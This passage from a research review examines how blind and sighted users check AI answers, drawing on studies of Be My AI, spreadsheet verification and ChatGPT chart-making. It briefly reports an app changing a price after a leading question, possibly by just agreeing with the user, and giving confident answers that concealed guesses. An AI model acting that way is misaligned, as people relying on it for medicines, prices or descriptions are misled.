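Others questioned the AI. Be My AI described the dog in a sample photo as a Rottweiler guide dog, which several participants doubted because Rottweilers are rarely guide dogs. One asked whether it was sure about the breed and got a confident answer. He then wrote, "Prove to me that it's a guide dog," and the app replied that it had assumed this because of a white cane in the picture. Asking for evidence revealed a guess that asking whether the app was sure had not, though the guess was about the dog's role rather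 than the breed participants had doubted.

A follow-up question can also reinforce a mistake. One interviewee in *Misfitting With AI* sent Be My AI a photo from a nature trail, and it described the person's white cane as a hiking pole. The user asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane, and the app again said it was a hiking pole. The user knew it was a cane, but someone asking about an unfamiliar object could have taken the second answer as confirmation.

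### Colors, medicines and printed text

How much people check depends on what they ask about. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 11 blind people use Be My AI in a lab and then for ten days in their daily lives. The participants together recorded 418 interactions and discussed many of them in interviews.

One participant said she would ask about a color "a couple of times to make sure", especially with black, gray and navy. Consistent answers made her more confident. But poor light can make navy look black every time, so a new photo in daylight would be a better check.

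When reading important text such as medication labels and medical reports, participants wanted either to ask a sighted person or to compare several AI tools. Some preferred sighted help for medication.

Participants checked printed text less often than descriptions or directions, and generally trusted it if it matched their expectations. One assumed that "the app would not invent information" that wasn't on a package. The wrong outputs that participants accepted typically came from text in complicated layouts, such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which were also hard to verify. People seem to have checked least in one of the areas where they accepted errors, although the researchers describe only a few such cases.

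Another participant got a price of $699.90 for a dog bed and asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" The app then gave the correct price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had read the label again or simply agreed with him.

Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, interviewed 20 blind screen reader users, who were critical of both AI and human help and treated all information as tentative. The users picked out useful clues from sources they knew made mistakes, rather than expecting any source to be correct and complete. This attitude can protect a user from trusting one source too much, but it doesn't show which claim to check.

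### What prompts a check when nothing conflicts

Adnin and Das identify four factors that determine whether blind users verify an answer, none of which requires a second output: the context in which they will use it, the stakes, whether they can verify it, and how believable it seems.

High stakes are a common reason to check. Adnin and Das's participants agreed that it wasn't safe to rely completely on AI for financial or medical decisions, for professional or academic work, or for anything they would share publicly. Kelley and colleagues found similar reasons among the general public, including fear of looking stupid or sending a client something wrong.

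Checking answers when the stakes are high is especially useful against errors that several models share, because the decision to check doesn't depend on what the outputs say. Someone who always asks a pharmacist about a dose will do so even if three models agree on the wrong one. But people have to recognize that a mistake would matter, and they may not realize beforehand that a wrong washing machine setting could ruin their clothes.

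An implausible claim can also prompt a check. When Be My AI gave the expiration date on a bag of salad as February 2024, a participant in *Say It My Way* knew the salad couldn't be that old. *More Than Just Access* (2026) describes a blind user who knew the subject and so caught a mistaken measurement that the AI had given with no sign of doubt.

Implausible claims are sometimes true. Be My AI described a vending machine in a school staff room, which surprised a participant who had worked at several schools and never seen one in a staff room. The participant asked a colleague, who confirmed that it was there. Rejecting the description without asking would have meant treating a correct description as an error.

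The larger problem is that many errors are plausible. One of Adnin and Das's participants received a Be My AI description of a raincoat with a pattern of hearts and stars, but the pattern was clouds and raindrops. Someone who didn't know the coat would have no reason to doubt the description. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only suspicious answers may not check an output whose errors are all hard to spot.

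Knowing a tool's weaknesses can also prompt people to check its output. Blind users who often read scanned text know that software confuses "m" with "rn", so they silently correct "dot corn" to "dot com". Some people avoid using a tool for tasks they expect it to do badly and can't easily check, such as looking for stains on clothes. But people learn these weaknesses mainly from errors they have noticed, so they may never learn that a tool often leaves out warnings.

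Users can also misjudge the cause of an error. In Adnin and Das's sessions, Be My AI consistently swapped the objects in a person's left and right hands. One participant wondered whether the upload had flipped the picture, but it hadn't. Other participants blamed poor photos or their own prompts for bad answers, and people who always blame the photo won't learn what the model gets wrong.

The medicine bottle from the first section shows how these triggers differ:

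| Reason for checking | Every description gives 8 mg instead of 6 mg | Every description omits the drowsiness warning |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | The user checks the dose | The user finds the warning only if the check covers more than the dose |
| Implausible claim | The user checks only if 8 mg seems wrong | No claim looks wrong |
| Known weakness | The user checks if they know that models misread numbers | The user checks if they know that descriptions leave out warnings |

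### When checking takes too much work

People may want to check an answer and still not do it. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a blind user who followed an AI's instructions for changing a setting in the JAWS screen reader. When nothing happened, the user repeated the steps two or three times in case they had missed something, then concluded that the instructions were wrong. To check each instruction, a blind user may have to carry it out, listen to the screen reader, and make sure nothing else has changed. A wrong instruction can also disrupt the accessibility settings the user needs to undo the change.

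Sighted people have a similar problem. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of data analysis with AI, one participant tried to "verify everything" but said this took a lot of time and wasn't always possible. Another found it hard to check answers in fields they didn't understand well, which are the fields where people most need help.

Adding sources to an answer doesn't always lead users to check it. One of Adnin and Das's participants said that when an AI gives references, "then I don't have to fact check." The participant treated the references as a substitute for checking, even though they made checking easier.

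### Blind users checking AI in spreadsheets

Interviews depend on what people remember, but researchers can also watch people do a task with known answers. Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) did this in *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* with 12 blind people, who chose their own AI tool and screen reader. Some analyzed inflation data for 162 countries from 2013 to 2023, and others edited a table of marks for 100 students. Accuracy mattered in both tasks, and each session lasted about two hours.

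All 12 participants checked the AI's work. They inspected cells and used Excel's search and filter functions, asked the same AI follow-up questions, or drew on what they already knew about the data. Nine gave the output to a different AI, especially for visual work such as charts, and all but one said they would ask a sighted person to check visual work. Using a second AI was much more common in this group than among the survey's respondents, probably because a screen reader gives little information about how a chart looks.

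Even so, participants missed about half of the visual errors, which included missing charts, wrong data points and wrong colors. The researchers observed only 18 errors, 15 of them visual, so the exact share is uncertain, but the study shows that people can check every time and still miss many errors.

Perera and colleagues also found that participants sometimes became confident in a wrong result when several chats or models gave the same answer. The measurements of overlapping mistakes would predict such shared errors, and here they occurred during realistic work.

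The second AI also couldn't detect errors in parts of the spreadsheet that were off the screen, because image-description tools worked from screenshots. A user could scroll and take another screenshot, but would first need to suspect that something was missing.

### Novices who had doubts but rarely checked

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training or practical experience in data visualization make charts with ChatGPT. Each person received data on films or cars and had unlimited time to complete three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best. After each task, they wrote down three to five things they had learned from the charts or from ChatGPT's comments.

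Eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT's work. One said it can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". But in 60 sessions, the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, each by a different person, two of whom were among the eight doubters. They mostly asked ChatGPT how it had calculated something. Participants tended to react only after something had visibly gone wrong.

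Of the 178 charts, 22 were unusable and another 20 supported little or no useful interpretation. Participants also wrote down 11 false statements about the data. None came directly from ChatGPT's text, and in ten cases participants had drawn the wrong conclusion from a chart with design problems. Checking ChatGPT's comments alone wouldn't have prevented these mistakes.

Two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. Both calculations could have been correct. Each participant saw only one chart, but seeing both would have given them a reason to ask what the lines showed.

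Participants couldn't always fix the problems they noticed. They tried 16 times to make a cluttered chart easier to read, and failed 11 times. ChatGPT didn't identify any of the 42 worst charts as faulty, although it suggested optional improvements to 30 of them.

The count of three may be slightly low, because it comes from what participants typed and would miss anyone who silently compared a chart with the data. Still, the participants' ratings also suggest limited checking. On a five-point scale, their intention to verify the outputs averaged 2.93, while their confidence averaged 3.73.

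### Why surveys and observed tasks give different rates

In the survey, 75% of respondents said they check at least sometimes, while in the chart study only 3 of 20 people tried to verify the data during three tasks. These results can both be right, because people who check sometimes may not check during a particular set of three tasks. For example, if everyone had a 1-in-20 chance of checking each task, independent of the other tasks, they could all truthfully say that they check sometimes. But each person's chance of checking at least once in three tasks would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, which is roughly 3 people in 20.

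Surveys probably overstate checking for other reasons too. Kelley and colleagues asked respondents how often AI makes mistakes, and what kinds, just before the question about checking, which reminded them why they ought to check. Checking also sounds responsible, and people may remember the few answers they looked up better than the many they didn't.

People can also be too positive about a tool when researchers are present. In the lab part of *Say It My Way*, one participant told Be My AI that its directions to a door were helpful, although she hadn't found the door from the app's answers alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to sound positive about the technology being tested.

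Laboratory tasks may understate how much people check AI output, because mistakes in the lab have no consequences. No client or employer sees a participant's chart, and nobody uses it to decide which films to invest in. Participants also work with unfamiliar data, without the colleagues, family members and objects they would normally use to check things. In daily life, an error can come to light later, for example when the wrong phone rings, but a one-hour session leaves little time for that.

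Observation can also have the opposite effect. Perera and colleagues, who were studying how people verify AI output, chose tasks where accuracy mattered, and all their participants checked it. The participants who used Chen and colleagues' comparison prototype were told to look for unreliable claims. Rates of checking in lab studies can therefore vary widely with the people, the task and the instructions.

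Everyday records avoid some of these problems. *Say It My Way* includes 363 interactions from daily life, and in 38 of them the user asked nothing after the app's first description. In nearly all of those 38, the user said the description had met their goal. But participants chose which interactions to submit and judged for themselves whether an answer had met their goal, so some answers they considered successful may have been wrong.

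The evidence is also getting old. The interviews for *Misfitting With AI* date from 2023, and Adnin and Das's from early 2024, when many of their participants used ChatGPT 3.5. Kelley and colleagues point out that people may become more or less inclined to check as mistakes become fewer or more subtle. A newer survey could find less checking even if people had become better at deciding when to check.

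### Errors that nobody noticed

Interviewees can't report errors they never noticed. A person can describe a wrong phone extension because the call failed, or a wrong date on a salad because the date was absurd. Someone who accepted a believable but false color, or never learned that the outputs had omitted a warning, has nothing to report. Interviews therefore overrepresent implausible errors and underrepresent errors and omissions that the outputs share.

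Unnoticed errors also distort people's sense of how reliable a tool is. In Hong and Kacorri's object-recognition task, the app was wrong 24% of the time and participants caught about half of its errors. If they judged the app by the errors they caught, it would seem wrong only about 12% of the time. Several of Adnin and Das's participants put the accuracy of ChatGPT's general answers at 90% or higher. Those estimates may be right for easy questions, but they could also partly reflect errors the users had missed.

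To count unnoticed errors, researchers need to know the right answers, as they did in the spreadsheet study. They can also plant errors in a task, as in several of the reading experiments, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones people come across in daily life.

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues have published 408 interactions from *Say It My Way*, with the photos and conversations. These offer another way to measure unnoticed errors. Sighted reviewers could compare each answer with its photo and count the errors in interactions that users considered successful, though they couldn't judge anything outside the photo. Before reading the app's answer, reviewers should list what the user needed to know, because otherwise they might overlook the same omissions as the user.
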